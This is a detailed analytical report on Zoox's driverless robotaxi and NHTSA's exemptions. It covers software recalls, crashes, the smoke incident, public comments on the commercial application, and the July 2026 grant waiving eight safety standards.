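On August 26, 2025, three weeks after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, a robotaxi took a right turn too wide, crossed partly into the opposing lane, and stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

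Nobody hit the vehicle. Zoox searched its driving data for similar behavior at or near intersections and kept monitoring until December 5. By then it had found 62 instances of a vehicle partly or completely crossing a lane line without needing to. None led to a collision, but in some the vehicle had stopped in front of the oncoming lane, where another driver might not have noticed it in time.

The problem had several causes. The software mislabeled double-parked vehicles, handled unexpected route changes badly, and sometimes left a car over the line after maneuvering clumsily to avoid blocking cross traffic.

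Zoox talked with NHTSA throughout about how often the crossings happened, how serious they were and what caused them. The agency would have known about many of them anyway, because the exemption required Zoox to report unexpected lane departures by the exempted robotaxis. That requirement did not cover the converted cars, and Zoox did not say how many of the 62 crossings involved them.

An update on November 7 fixed some of the causes. Zoox developed a second update between December 8 and 18, and its safety committee decided on December 16 to file a recall. By December 19, every vehicle in use on public roads had the new software.

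The complete fix took 115 days, compared with 9 days after the Las Vegas crash and 13 after the scooter collision. Zoox had some reason to take longer, because it was looking for several causes in many small events, none of which had hurt anyone. But it also opened its service to the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco during those months, and its recall report does not mention a pause in operations. A company has to file only once it decides that it has a defect, so it can keep operating its vehicles while it analyzes a problem. In this case NHTSA at least knew about the problem during the analysis.

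### Crashes that did not lead to a recall

On January 17, 2026, a robotaxi in San Francisco's Mission District hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac as its owner, Jamel Durden, was getting out. Mission Local (2026) reported that Durden had injured a hand. Photographs from the scene showed the Cadillac's door smashed in and the robotaxi's glass doors cracked, according to SFist (2026).

Zoox said the door opened suddenly and the robotaxi detected it and tried to avoid it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540* notes that police opened an investigation and the California Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed the crash. Human drivers also hit opening doors, and whether this robotaxi drove badly depends on how much time and room it had to avoid the door. The exemption required Zoox to give NHTSA video of the whole event, which could probably settle the question, but neither Zoox nor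 NHTSA had to publish it.

SFist also mentions a collision with an e-bike rider in San Francisco in April 2025, four days before the Las Vegas crash. Zoox did not cite that collision in any of its five recalls.

### Heavy smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a Zoox remote assistant, and first responders put cones across two of the three through lanes. Zoox gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and said its review had found no injuries.

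Quartz (2026) described the last step differently, reporting that an employee "took remote control" and backed the car out. The difference matters because the exemption limited remote driving to recovery and other short tasks. Backing out of a fire scene might have qualified as recovery, but Zoox described the step as guidance.

The demonstration exemption already prohibited driving in heavy smoke. Zoox can follow this rule fairly easily when the hazard is forecast, by keeping its cars off the road. But a fire starts without warning, so following the rule then depends on the car or a remote assistant detecting the smoke. In this case the software did not detect it in time.

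Whether the car violated the exemption is debatable. NHTSA's exception for brief emergency deviations would cover backing out of the smoke, but it is harder to apply to driving in, since the car had failed to react to the smoke at all. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes the fault but does not call the event a violation.

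The reporting rules worked better. Zoox notified NHTSA of the June 20 event on June 25, within the five business days allowed for events without a crash or injury. It looked for similar events and found none. It filed the recall on July 8 and updated the robotaxis on July 15.

Zoox left the space for the cause blank in its recall filing. The recall covers software in use since April 23, and Zoox did not say whether earlier versions could detect smoke. If they could, the April software would have been less capable in this respect, and the exemption required each new version to have at least the same level of functionality.

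Zoox also did not report a pause in service, although it had done so after both crashes in 2025. It did strengthen its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. Zoox did not date that step precisely in the first version of the recall report, which it sent to NHTSA on July 8. In the updated version, it dated the step after its July 7 decision to file a recall. If that is right, the robotaxis could have run for more than two weeks after the fire with no new precautions.

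The problem extended beyond Zoox. About a week before the company announced the recall, the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### What the counts leave out

The five recalls suggest both that Zoox's monitoring worked and that new faults kept appearing in the software. Zoox found most of the 62 lane crossings by searching its own data, before anyone had been hurt. But the fault in the scooter case had been in the software since August 2024, and Zoox's April 2025 update did not remove it. Two of the recalls, which followed the San Francisco motorcycle crash and the Las Vegas driveway crash, addressed software that wrongly predicted what another road user would do.

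Some evidence suggests that the repairs lasted. Zoox told NHTSA that neither braking problem had recurred after April 28, 2024, and the agency cited Zoox's data when it closed the investigation. No comparable public data exists for the later fixes.

The number of recalls also depends on how willing a company is to file them. After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox wrote on its blog that it was "essential that we remain transparent" (James, 2025, *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*). The company had spent months arguing that the hard braking was not a defect, but in December it filed a recall over lane crossings that had caused no collisions. It may have become more open, or NHTSA may have been watching it more closely under the exemption. A company that fixed the same faults without filing recalls would have a shorter list of recalls, but its cars would be no safer.

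The count of 62 lane crossings means little without the mileage for those months, which Zoox did not publish. The rate would be one crossing every 1,600 miles if the vehicles drove 100,000 miles, or one every 16,000 if they drove a million. Nobody keeps a matching count of how often human drivers cross a line unnecessarily.

Crash reports have the same weakness. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, pointed out that most companies do not report how far their autonomous vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) also reported the institute's concern that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report. These companies report many minor collisions that human drivers would not.

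A simple count of Zoox's crash reports can mislead because it may include crashes that didn't involve the robotaxi. Two of the company's reports from 2026 involved converted Highlanders. In January, an SUV swerved in front of one without signaling, and the resulting crash caused a minor injury, according to Platform Aeronaut. The site also reported that in April, a car backing out of a parking spot in San Francisco bumped another Highlander that had stopped behind traffic at a red light.

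### The argument over safety data

Critics of Zoox's application for a commercial exemption complained mainly that it lacked evidence. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Funk and O'Neil that it contained "lots of promises" but "no data behind the promises". The group's president, Cathy Chase, told Axios there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe.

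In its comment *Zoox; Temporary Exemption from Various Requirements* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, asked for more detail on the roads, traffic and weather in which the car can drive safely. It also asked how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure, and raised the risk of hacking. If NHTSA granted the exemption anyway, the federation wanted it to require data on malfunctions, remote interventions and lost connections.

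NHTSA was already collecting much of that data under the demonstration exemption, along with each robotaxi's monthly mileage. It could therefore have calculated at least rough crash rates, while critics outside the agency could not. Their complaint is strongest as an argument for publishing the data NHTSA already had.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, supported the application. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, argued that backing applications like Zoox's would help the United States keep its leadership in the industry at a time when China was ahead in miles driven, rides and vehicles in operation. Competition with China may bear on whether an exemption serves the public interest, but it does not address the complaint about safety data.

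Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, defended the agency's enforcement record to Funk and O'Neil, saying it had responded to unsafe behavior by autonomous vehicles with investigations and recalls, and that "we jump on that really quickly". That is a fair description of the smoke case, but less so of the hard-braking case, in which the recall came ten months after the investigation began.

When NHTSA granted the commercial exemption on the equal-safety basis, it again noted that there were no performance requirements for an ADS, and added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety for an exemption. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* notes that the agency wants to use the reports it requires from Zoox to help develop a national standard. Axios reported that NHTSA and a group of technical experts would try to write the first performance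 standards for automated vehicles over the next three years. The agency hopes to finish its broader competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

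## The application for permission to charge fares, August 2025 to April 2026

On June 13, 2025, eight days after Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption, NHTSA announced that it would speed up its reviews of commercial exemptions. In an open letter, NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, wrote that applications for vehicles with automated driving systems had taken so long partly because staff often had to ask applicants for more information. Staff had also struggled to write fixed conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose technology and operations keep changing.

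NHTSA planned a remedy for each problem. It would publish better application instructions "shortly", so companies would know from the start what to send. It would also put operating terms in letters it could update later, instead of setting them all when it granted the exemption.

Suppose a company wants to start on city streets at 25 mph and hopes to use freeways two years later. With fixed conditions, NHTSA would have to decide about freeways before the first car carried a paying passenger. With letters, it can first decide whether the vehicle qualifies for an exemption, then approve city streets, and consider freeways after seeing how the car performs. The agency already worked this way in AVEP, its program for demonstration exemptions. It said it would adopt the new approach immediately and expected to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

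The public loses some influence under this arrangement. Congress requires NHTSA to invite comments on an application for a commercial exemption, but the operating terms may change long after the comment period closes. When the agency later asked for comments on Zoox's application, it promised to publish any letters that changed the terms, but not to ask for comments on them first.

### Eleven months from application to exemption

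Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the company asked for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. Those are the maximums for an exemption on the equal-safety basis.

| Date | Step | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
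| August 22, 2025 | Zoox applied | 0 |
| September 25, 2025 | NHTSA published a notice that it had received the application | 34 |
| January 15, 2026 | Zoox answered NHTSA's questions | 146 |
| January 28, 2026 | Zoox supplied new versions of several appendices | 159 |
| March 3, 2026 | Zoox supplied a public version of its confidential appendices | 193 |
| March 11, 2026 | NHTSA asked for public comments | 201 |
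| April 10, 2026 | Comments were due | 231 |
| July 31, 2026 | The exemption took effect | 343 |

In its first notice, *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), NHTSA told the public where to find a redacted copy of the application and said it would ask for comments once it had enough information to consider the merits. It asked for them five and a half months later.

Follow-up questions took up at least part of that time, although the June letter was meant partly to reduce them. NHTSA asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle's design, its driving system and how the company would operate it. It is unclear when the agency sent the questions, so either NHTSA or Zoox could have caused the delay. The promised instructions may also have come too late to help, since Baker Donelson lists them among the reforms made around the time of the July 2026 decision, almost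 a year after Zoox applied.

The review took 343 days, just under a year. Nuro's review had taken 16 months, and General Motors never received a decision. When NHTSA asked for comments on Zoox's application, ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis* noted that the agency had spent years on similar requests without taking final action.

NHTSA had granted the demonstration request in 60 days, less than a fifth of the time it took on the commercial application. The public comment period accounts for only 30 days of the difference. The agency also had to make formal findings on the car's overall safety and the public interest, which the demonstration exemption did not require. It spent 112 days on the application after the comment period closed.

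The delay cost Zoox fares and made its plans less certain, but the company could keep running its free service throughout.

### What Zoox had to submit

Zoox applied on the equal-safety basis, so NHTSA's regulations (49 CFR 555.6(d)) required it to provide a detailed analysis of the car's overall safety, explaining how the car differs from a compliant one and describing any safety features that the standards do not require. Zoox had to include the results of any tests that showed the car falling short of a standard or that supported its claim of equal safety. It also had to show that compliance would prevent it from selling the car, and say whether it intended to comply once the exemption ended. Separately, it had to argue that an exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act.

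In its application, Zoox described the car and the driving system, identified the parts of the design that made certification impossible, and outlined its operating procedures. In its comment, MEMA (2026), a trade association for vehicle suppliers, cited pages 8 to 18 of the application for the description of the missing driver controls, the unusual seating, the sensors and the way the safety systems work together. NHTSA counted nine appendices supporting the safety argument.

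Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of the application, the appendices and its answers to the agency confidential, so the public could read only redacted versions. The docket, the public file for the case, also contained an owner's manual, an airbag label, a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Nobody can buy the car, but the crash-protection standard, No. 208, requires certain airbag information in the owner's manual as well as on labels.

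Commenters had 30 days to read the complete public file, although the redacted application had been available since September. NHTSA asked what conditions it should set if it granted the exemption, but it did not propose any. It said only that some conditions might last for a fixed period and others for the vehicle's useful life, and that it might change the operating terms by letter.

They also had some reason to think that the government wanted to approve the application. The day before the request for comments appeared, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the step "a major milestone" toward a "streamlined pathway" for deploying new kinds of autonomous fleets (Insurance Journal, 2026). NHTSA wrote in the request that it had not yet decided on the merits.

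The agency received 120 comments. The supporters included business and technology groups, a free-market think tank and an organization of blind Americans. Transport unions were among the opponents.

### Standards written for a human driver

Several supporters argued, much as Zoox had since 2022, that rules about pedals and mirrors protect people only when a person is driving. The R Street Institute wrote that these requirements reflect an assumption about who controls the car and are not an objective definition of safety. It wanted NHTSA to judge designs by their results. An autonomous car relies on overlapping sensors, onboard computing and backup systems, none of which has an equivalent in a human driver.

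Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that without an exemption, equipment meant for human drivers could interfere with the driving system. The letter gives no example, but one would be a brake pedal that a passenger could press by accident.

MEMA, which does not usually comment on individual applications, made this argument in the most detail. It suggested that a rule needs updating when it requires particular hardware, rests on outdated assumptions about technology, and holds back something demonstrably better. Its main example was the US standard that still requires mirrors, even though cameras and screens can show a driver a wider view with smaller blind spots.

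The argument works well for the windshield wipers, the defroster, the mirrors and the brake pedal. It is less complete for the three standards on the cabin interior, the window glass and crash protection, which protect passengers whoever is driving. MEMA partly addressed this by pointing out that crash-protection rules may assume forward-facing seats, and not all the seats in Zoox's car face forward. That is a reason to test the car differently, but Zoox still had to show through its own analysis and tests that the car protects its passengers equally well.

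NHTSA accepted Zoox's case for all eight standards.

MEMA's support was conditional on evidence of equal safety, and it asked NHTSA to explain, using transparent and objective criteria, how it measures that for unusual designs. This is a good request, because "overall" safety has no obvious unit, and reasonable engineers could disagree about how much a better airbag offsets a missing piece of equipment. MEMA described the legal test as whether an exemption would help a company develop or evaluate a new safety feature, which is a different ground from the one Zoox used.

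### Benefits to the public

Much of the support concerned the other finding that NHTSA had to make, that an exemption was consistent with the public interest.

Crenshaw cited a study for the Chamber that estimated widespread use of autonomous passenger vehicles could prevent about 1.4 million crashes and 12,000 deaths a year in the United States, saving $94 billion. The estimate is for a country where autonomous cars are common and safe. It gives a reason to want such cars eventually, but little evidence about the effect of one company's fleet and none about whether Zoox's car is safe.

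The American Council of the Blind had a more direct interest in the service. Its advocacy director, Claire Stanley, wrote that a lack of accessible transportation keeps many people from work, school and medical care. The American Council of the Blind (2026) reported that several of its members had tried the robotaxi and advised Zoox on making it more accessible. For a blind passenger, a car that comes to the door and needs no driver is useful even if it is no safer than an ordinary taxi. But Waymo's cars offer much the same benefit without an exemption, so the case for Zoox in particular depends on how accessible its design turns out to be.

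Petricone and Negatu (2026), writing for the Consumer Technology Association, also mentioned older people and others who cannot drive. They noted that the decision would matter beyond Zoox because other manufacturers were planning purpose-built vehicles. They encouraged NHTSA to keep using its exemption powers while it updated the standards.

R Street was more worried about delay. It argued that companies would invest less in building autonomous vehicles in the United States if they could not tell how long a review would take. It cited NHTSA's June 2025 letter when describing the exemption process. It also saw exemptions as a controlled way to collect data from real traffic that NHTSA could use to write better standards. NHTSA adopted that idea when it set Zoox's reporting requirements.

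### Whether to write the rules first

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a union federation, wanted NHTSA to write rules before granting exemptions, and accused the agency of "governing by exemption". It predicted that if Zoox succeeded, many similar applications would follow, and the terms of Zoox's exemption would become the industry standard without anyone adopting them as a rule. It also endorsed comments from three member unions: the Transport Workers Union, the transportation division of SMART, and the Service Employees International Union.

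The federation supported its case with NHTSA's own guidance. The agency had written that exemptions are not meant to excuse a vehicle simply because compliance would be inconvenient or would conflict with the manufacturer's preferred design. It had also suggested that a manufacturer with a design very different from anything on the road might do best to ask the agency to change the rules.

This describes Zoox fairly well, since nothing forced the company to build a car without a brake pedal, and Waymo had shown that a robotaxi can work with one. But the guidance rules out only exemptions that rest on preference alone. Congress expressly allowed exemptions for vehicles that are as safe overall as compliant ones, whatever the reason for the design, and did not limit how many standards an exemption can cover. The unions' objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of policy than as a reading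 of the law.

Unions and companies both wanted new rules, but different ones. MEMA and the Consumer Technology Association mainly wanted NHTSA to remove or rewrite requirements that assume a human driver, while the unions wanted enforceable requirements for autonomous vehicles. If NHTSA only removed the brake pedal requirement, Zoox would no longer need an exemption from it, but there would still be no federal standard for how well its car drives.

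NHTSA is revising its existing standards and developing performance standards. Duffy approved another round of revisions in March, and Baker Donelson notes that the agency plans to change most of the provisions from which it exempted Zoox. NHTSA has budgeted $5 million for A2SCEND, its three-year project on performance standards, and hopes to have the first ones by January 2029.

Zoox's exemption expires on July 31, 2028. If NHTSA takes all the time this schedule allows, it will have to decide whether to renew the exemption before it has any performance standards, which is the sequence the unions opposed. But waiting for those standards would have delayed Zoox's paid service by years. That delay would have been easier to justify if it had also applied to companies using conventional cars, which could continue charging for rides without such standards.

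### Whether there was enough evidence

Crenshaw praised the "extensive information and data" in the application, while Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that there was no data behind Zoox's promises. They may have been looking for different kinds of data. Crenshaw meant data on the vehicle's design. Safety advocates also want to know how often the car crashes, stops unexpectedly or needs help, and how that compares with human drivers.

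The equal-safety basis makes this disagreement hard to settle. The safety standards do not cover driving, so a compliant car can be driven well or badly. If NHTSA compares equipment alone, a car with strong crash protection could qualify even if its software drove badly. To include the driving, NHTSA would need a measure of how well the ADS should perform, which it acknowledged it does not yet have.

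The redactions added to the problem because outside engineers could challenge only the parts of Zoox's reasoning that were in the public file, whereas NHTSA could examine everything and ask for more. The agency also had the monthly reports from the demonstration service, which critics could not see.

R Street and MEMA both valued exemptions partly for the evidence they produce. This is reasonable, because closed-course testing cannot reproduce years of city traffic. But evidence that arrives after the decision can only help NHTSA correct a mistake. The agency can do so by withdrawing Zoox's exemption over a serious safety problem, according to a Reuters report cited by Carscoops (2026).

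### Operating limits

The unions wanted clear, enforceable limits on where and in what conditions the car may drive. They warned that otherwise it could end up in situations it was not equipped to handle, and asked that NHTSA approve any change in advance.

NHTSA largely met this request. It sets the limits in Operational Authorizations. Baker Donelson explains that a company starts with an initial authorization and must ask for changes. The conditions include a ban on driving in bad weather. NHTSA had withheld the approved routes under the demonstration exemption, but Zoox now has to publish a map of where its cars operate, according to Carscoops. This partly addresses the complaint about secrecy.

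Whether a car without wipers is as safe as one with them may depend on how much rain it drives in. NHTSA made its finding of equal safety in July 2026, but it can expand the authorizations as Zoox's technology matures. If it later lets the cars drive in heavy rain, it will need evidence that the finding still holds there, and the public may not get to comment on that evidence.

### Getting out of the car, and hacking

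The federation also linked the missing driver controls to a fear that passengers could be trapped after a crash or system failure. This link is weak, because a steering wheel would not help passengers open the doors. The more serious concern is that no driver is there to help a passenger who is injured, confused or unable to open the sliding doors, or to judge whether it is safe to step out into traffic.

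The docket includes a rescue sheet, which typically shows firefighters where they can safely cut into a vehicle. Zoox had also supplied an emergency response guide and training material. These documents help rescuers, but passengers may have to manage by themselves for the first few minutes, perhaps with advice from Zoox's remote staff, who can tell someone how to open a door but cannot pull them out. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA requires trained remote assistants to be available at all times and does not allow children under eight to ride alone.

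The federation warned that hackers could break into the car's software or its connections and interfere with the controls. Any robotaxi has this weakness, including those that need no exemption. It matters somewhat more in Zoox's car because nobody aboard could take over the steering or press a brake pedal, although passengers in a Waymo are not supposed to do that either.

NHTSA requires all of Zoox's remote operators to work in the United States, according to Carscoops. That probably makes them easier to supervise, but a hacker can attack an American operations center from anywhere. The exemption also includes what Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch", which lets NHTSA order every vehicle to stop operating if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk. Such an order could limit the damage from an attack, but if Zoox carries it out by sending a single command to the whole fleet, that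 command will also need protection from hackers.

### The conditions the unions asked for

The federation proposed conditions in case NHTSA approved the application anyway. Zoox would have to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times and report on its safety workforce. It would also have to report malfunctions, remote help, lost connections, safe stops when a car cannot finish its trip, and "clustering", which presumably means several cars getting stuck in the same place.

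Baker Donelson's summary shows that the final conditions overlap considerably with those of the demonstration exemption. Zoox must still report each month on how the cars perform and hand over data and video after an incident. It must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. These reports go to the agency, so a transit worker who shares the road with the robotaxis will not necessarily see them.

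The federation's last proposal was to bar Zoox from marketing the car to public transportation agencies, or for any use that would need an exemption from another federal agency. The federation said it had an interest in the case because transit workers would encounter the robotaxis on the job. Bus drivers also have reason to worry that a city might replace a bus route with robotaxis. Neither Baker Donelson nor Carscoops mentions such a ban among the conditions. The ban would have had little to do with whether the car is as safe as a compliant one, but NHTSA also had to consider the public interest, and it has broad power to set the terms of an exemption.

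## The July 2026 decision and how it differs from the demonstration exemption

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced an exemption that allows Zoox to charge for rides in its robotaxi. The exemption took effect the next day and runs until July 31, 2028. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* calls the box-shaped vehicle the "Zoox sedan" and excuses it from certain requirements in eight safety standards.

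Under the demonstration exemption, NHTSA lifted the entire ban on noncompliant vehicles for a list of specific cars. The commercial exemption is narrower in one respect, because the car must still meet every requirement that NHTSA did not waive. Zoox therefore has to certify its cars again, this time with a label on each car naming the standards that the car does not fully meet.

### Eight standards and one finding

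The legal test concerns "overall" safety, so NHTSA did not need to find an equally good substitute for every missing part. The agency concluded that the car as a whole "would provide an equivalent level of safety" to a compliant one, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also accepted that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling or commercially deploying such a car.

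In its summary of the decision, NHTSA names the eight standards but not the individual clauses it waived. The requirements below bear most directly on Zoox's design, and each is listed with the question it raises for a comparison with an ordinary car.

| Standard | What it asks of an ordinary car | What Zoox's car has | Question for equal safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears the windshield | No defroster; the ADS does not look through the windshield | Do the sensors stay free of frost and condensation? |
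| No. 104, wiping and washing | Power-driven wipers and a washer | No wipers | Can the sensors cope with rain and dirt? |
| No. 108, lamps | Lamps and reflectors, and a turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns back | No steering wheel, and a body that can travel with either end in front | Can other road users read the car's signals as easily? |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a backup-camera image for the driver | No mirrors; cameras, radar and lidar in every direction | Does the ADS notice what an attentive driver would? |
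| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | Set stopping distances, and a foot control for the brakes | Brakes that the ADS applies | Does the car stop as quickly, even after a part fails? |
| No. 201, interior impact | Interior surfaces that limit injury when someone strikes them | A cabin with facing seats and no driver's position | Does the cabin protect people facing either way? |
| No. 205, glazing | Approved types of glass for each position | Windshield glass that inspectors in 2024 said was the wrong type | Could the glass injure passengers or let them through? |
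| No. 208, crash protection | Belts, airbags and limits on crash-test injuries | Belts at every seat and a horseshoe-shaped airbag | Do belts and airbags work as well in facing seats? |

Zoox's oldest argument, that equipment for a driver is useless without one, is only a partial answer to the first two questions. Wipers and defrosters exist because a driver cannot see well enough to steer safely through a wet or frosted windshield. A car without a driver doesn't need a clean windshield, but its cameras still need a clear view, and their lenses can also get wet or frosted. The ban on driving in bad weather reduces this problem, because the car does not have to match a car with wipers in conditions where it may not run.

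The lamps are a different case because they mainly serve people outside the car. A driver behind the robotaxi has to see red tail lamps and a clear turn signal, whichever end is the back. How the signal switches off matters much less. Software can cancel it when the car finishes its turn, instead of relying on a driver to straighten the wheel.

### Braking without a pedal

Standard No. 135 covers both how well the brakes work and how a person operates them. In the basic performance test, a car has to stop from 62 mph (100 km/h) within about 230 feet, which takes an average deceleration of a little over half a g. The standard separately requires a foot control.

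Zoox's car can take the stopping test without a brake pedal because an engineer can have the software command full braking at 62 mph and measure the stopping distance. According to Axios, NHTSA can ask questions in an exemption case such as whether the vehicle stops in at least as short a distance as a car with a pedal.

In a car with conventional hydraulic brakes, the pedal is also a fallback, because a driver who loses power assistance can still stop by pushing it much harder. No. 135 therefore includes tests with parts of the braking system disabled. Zoox's vehicle has no pedal, so it needs duplicate electronics, brake circuits and power supplies for the same protection. To be as safe as a compliant car, it must also stop adequately after a failure.

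If it does both, the case for waiving the pedal requirement is strong, because nobody in the cabin is watching the road, ready to press a pedal.

The stopping test in No. 135 begins only when someone applies the brakes. A car braking at the rate the test requires needs about 120 feet to stop from 45 mph. A driver who takes a second and a half to notice a hazard and react travels almost another 100 feet before braking. A computer might react much sooner, or it might not recognize the hazard at all, but No. 135 doesn't measure reaction time or hazard recognition.

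Six weeks before the decision, a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas. Its brakes evidently worked, but the software that should have detected the smoke failed, and no test of stopping distance would have exposed that failure.

### The windshield

Standard No. 205 is meant to reduce injuries when people hit the glass, keep the windows transparent enough for the driver to see, and keep people from being thrown through them in a crash. Only the transparency requirement serves no purpose in Zoox's car, which has no human driver.

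The waiver's effect on safety therefore depends largely on how the windshield differs from an ordinary one. If it lets through less light than No. 205 requires but is otherwise as strong, the waiver doesn't make passengers less safe. A different kind of glass would be a more serious difference. Ordinary windshields are laminated, with a plastic layer between two sheets of glass that holds the pieces together when the windshield breaks. Tempered glass, which carmakers commonly use in side windows, crumbles into small pieces and can leave an opening.

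The seating helps Zoox's case. In an ordinary car, a frontal crash throws the people in front toward the windshield. In Zoox's car, the two passengers at the front end sit with their backs to the glass, so the same crash presses them into their seats. The two passengers opposite face the glass from farther away and move toward the middle of the cabin, where their belts and airbags have to stop them.

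This makes it less likely that someone will hit the glass in a frontal crash. It helps less in a rollover, when people can move in any direction, or when an object comes through the windshield from outside. Impact tests on the glass and crash tests on the car could settle these points. NHTSA had more information in July 2026 than its inspectors had in 2024 because Zoox had since supplied a safety analysis.

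The finding also changed the legal meaning of the inspectors' report. In 2024, the glass was an apparent violation that could have led to a recall. The parts of No. 205 that NHTSA waived no longer apply to cars covered by the exemption, even if their glass is exactly the same.

### How well the car drives

NHTSA limited what its finding covers by stating in the grant that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance." Axios, which quoted the passage, took it to mean that NHTSA must consider only the vehicle's performance in these decisions, not the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

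NHTSA has a reasonable legal argument. Congress told it to compare the car with nonexempt vehicles, which include Waymo's converted Jaguars. No federal standard requires those Jaguars to drive well. If NHTSA had required a particular crash rate for Zoox's exemption, it would have held Zoox to a rule that Waymo, its main competitor, does not face.

The argument is weaker where the ADS performs the missing part's function. A mirror protects a cyclist because a driver looks into it, sees the cyclist and waits. Cameras can replace the mirror only if the software also recognizes the cyclist. To decide whether sensors make up for mirrors, NHTSA therefore has to consider, at least in part, how well the ADS perceives the road. The line between the vehicle and its driver is fairly clear for stopping distance but much less clear for rear visibility.

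Congress also used the phrase "overall safety level", which could include how often a vehicle crashes in real traffic. Most nonexempt vehicles have human drivers, so their crash record would give NHTSA a benchmark even without an ADS standard. That benchmark would not have been very informative in July 2026, because the robotaxis had driven only about 3 million miles. Americans die in traffic at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of average human drivers would have had roughly a 1-in-30 chance of a death over that distance. The figures for minor crashes and injuries would be more useful.

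NHTSA does ask applicants about driving. Sidley lists what the agency's new application instructions request for vehicles with an ADS, including:

- how many miles, vehicles and trips the applicant has used to test the system or a similar one, and in which places
- the company's safety case and its system for managing safety
- the highest speed, acceleration, braking and steering angle that the ADS can command
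- how the ADS handles emergencies and interacts with first responders
- what the vehicle does when it cannot continue

These are sensible questions, and the answers can reveal an obvious weakness, but they do not give NHTSA a threshold for passing or failing a system. An official could conclude from two companies' answers that one system drives better and still have no federal requirement that the other fails to meet.

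Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that the passage would help Tesla, whose two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has not applied for an exemption. Grant argued that NHTSA had now stated on the record that ADS performance "is not a central consideration" in meeting the standards, which would make it easier for Tesla to certify the car despite doubts about its camera-only driving system.

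That is right about the driving system, but it does not address the pedal. InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's to deploy the Cybercab. When Zoox tried to self-certify, inspectors listed eight apparent violations. Tesla can avoid the same dispute only if its car already meets the equipment rules or NHTSA changes them first. According to Axios, Tesla is counting on the rule change.

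### Operational Authorizations

NHTSA can restrict where and how the car drives after it grants an exemption, even if it cannot require good driving beforehand. Congress lets the agency issue commercial exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate". NHTSA wrote in its July 31 notice that it had rarely attached terms. When it did, it wrote a single set for the whole life of the vehicles.

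NHTSA divided the terms of Zoox's exemption between two documents. The grant in the Federal Register makes operational oversight of the cars a permanent condition, and an Operational Authorization sets the specific limits. NHTSA can replace the authorization when Zoox asks for looser limits or when a safety problem appears, without reopening the finding of equal safety.

NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the grant, so the company can immediately start making and deploying cars within the authorization's terms. Zoox did not need a second federal decision before charging fares, but it had to accept limits that the agency based on what the car could already do.

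Some of those limits, including the ban on driving in bad weather and the requirement for trained remote assistants, resemble the ones in the demonstration letter.

The first authorization must have covered Las Vegas, where Zoox planned to start charging on August 10. Zoox extended the service to Harry Reid International Airport on September 3, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Either the first authorization already covered the airport, or NHTSA approved the airport later, within five weeks, which is less than the 45 days it had told Zoox to allow for changes under the demonstration exemption.

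NHTSA will have to decide how much evidence justifies each expansion. For example, Zoox might ask to drive at 55 mph in Las Vegas after reporting six months of trips there at up to 45 mph with few hard stops and no injuries. That record would be encouraging, but it might not reveal a fault that causes crashes only at higher speeds. Zoox said the software fault involved in its April 2025 Las Vegas crash could cause a crash only above 40 mph. NHTSA could ask for closed-course tests at 55 mph or approve a few roads first. It could also approve the request outright, since no standard defines how much evidence is enough.

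In explaining the authorizations, NHTSA wrote more about expanding permissions as the technology improves than about withdrawing them, but also said that terms may need to change "as safety issues arise".

### Reports and defects

The value of the authorizations depends on the information behind them. Zoox submits monthly reports and incident data in addition to the crash reports it owes under the Standing General Order. NHTSA narrowed that order in 2025, removing types of crashes it had seldom followed up on, but wrote that most crashes covered by the earlier versions remained reportable.

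Waymo must report crashes under the order, but it doesn't need an exemption, so it doesn't have to file the monthly reports that Zoox's exemption requires. NHTSA may therefore learn more about the ordinary driving of Zoox's hundred or so cars than about that of Waymo's much larger fleet. This difference has little to do with which company poses the greater risk.

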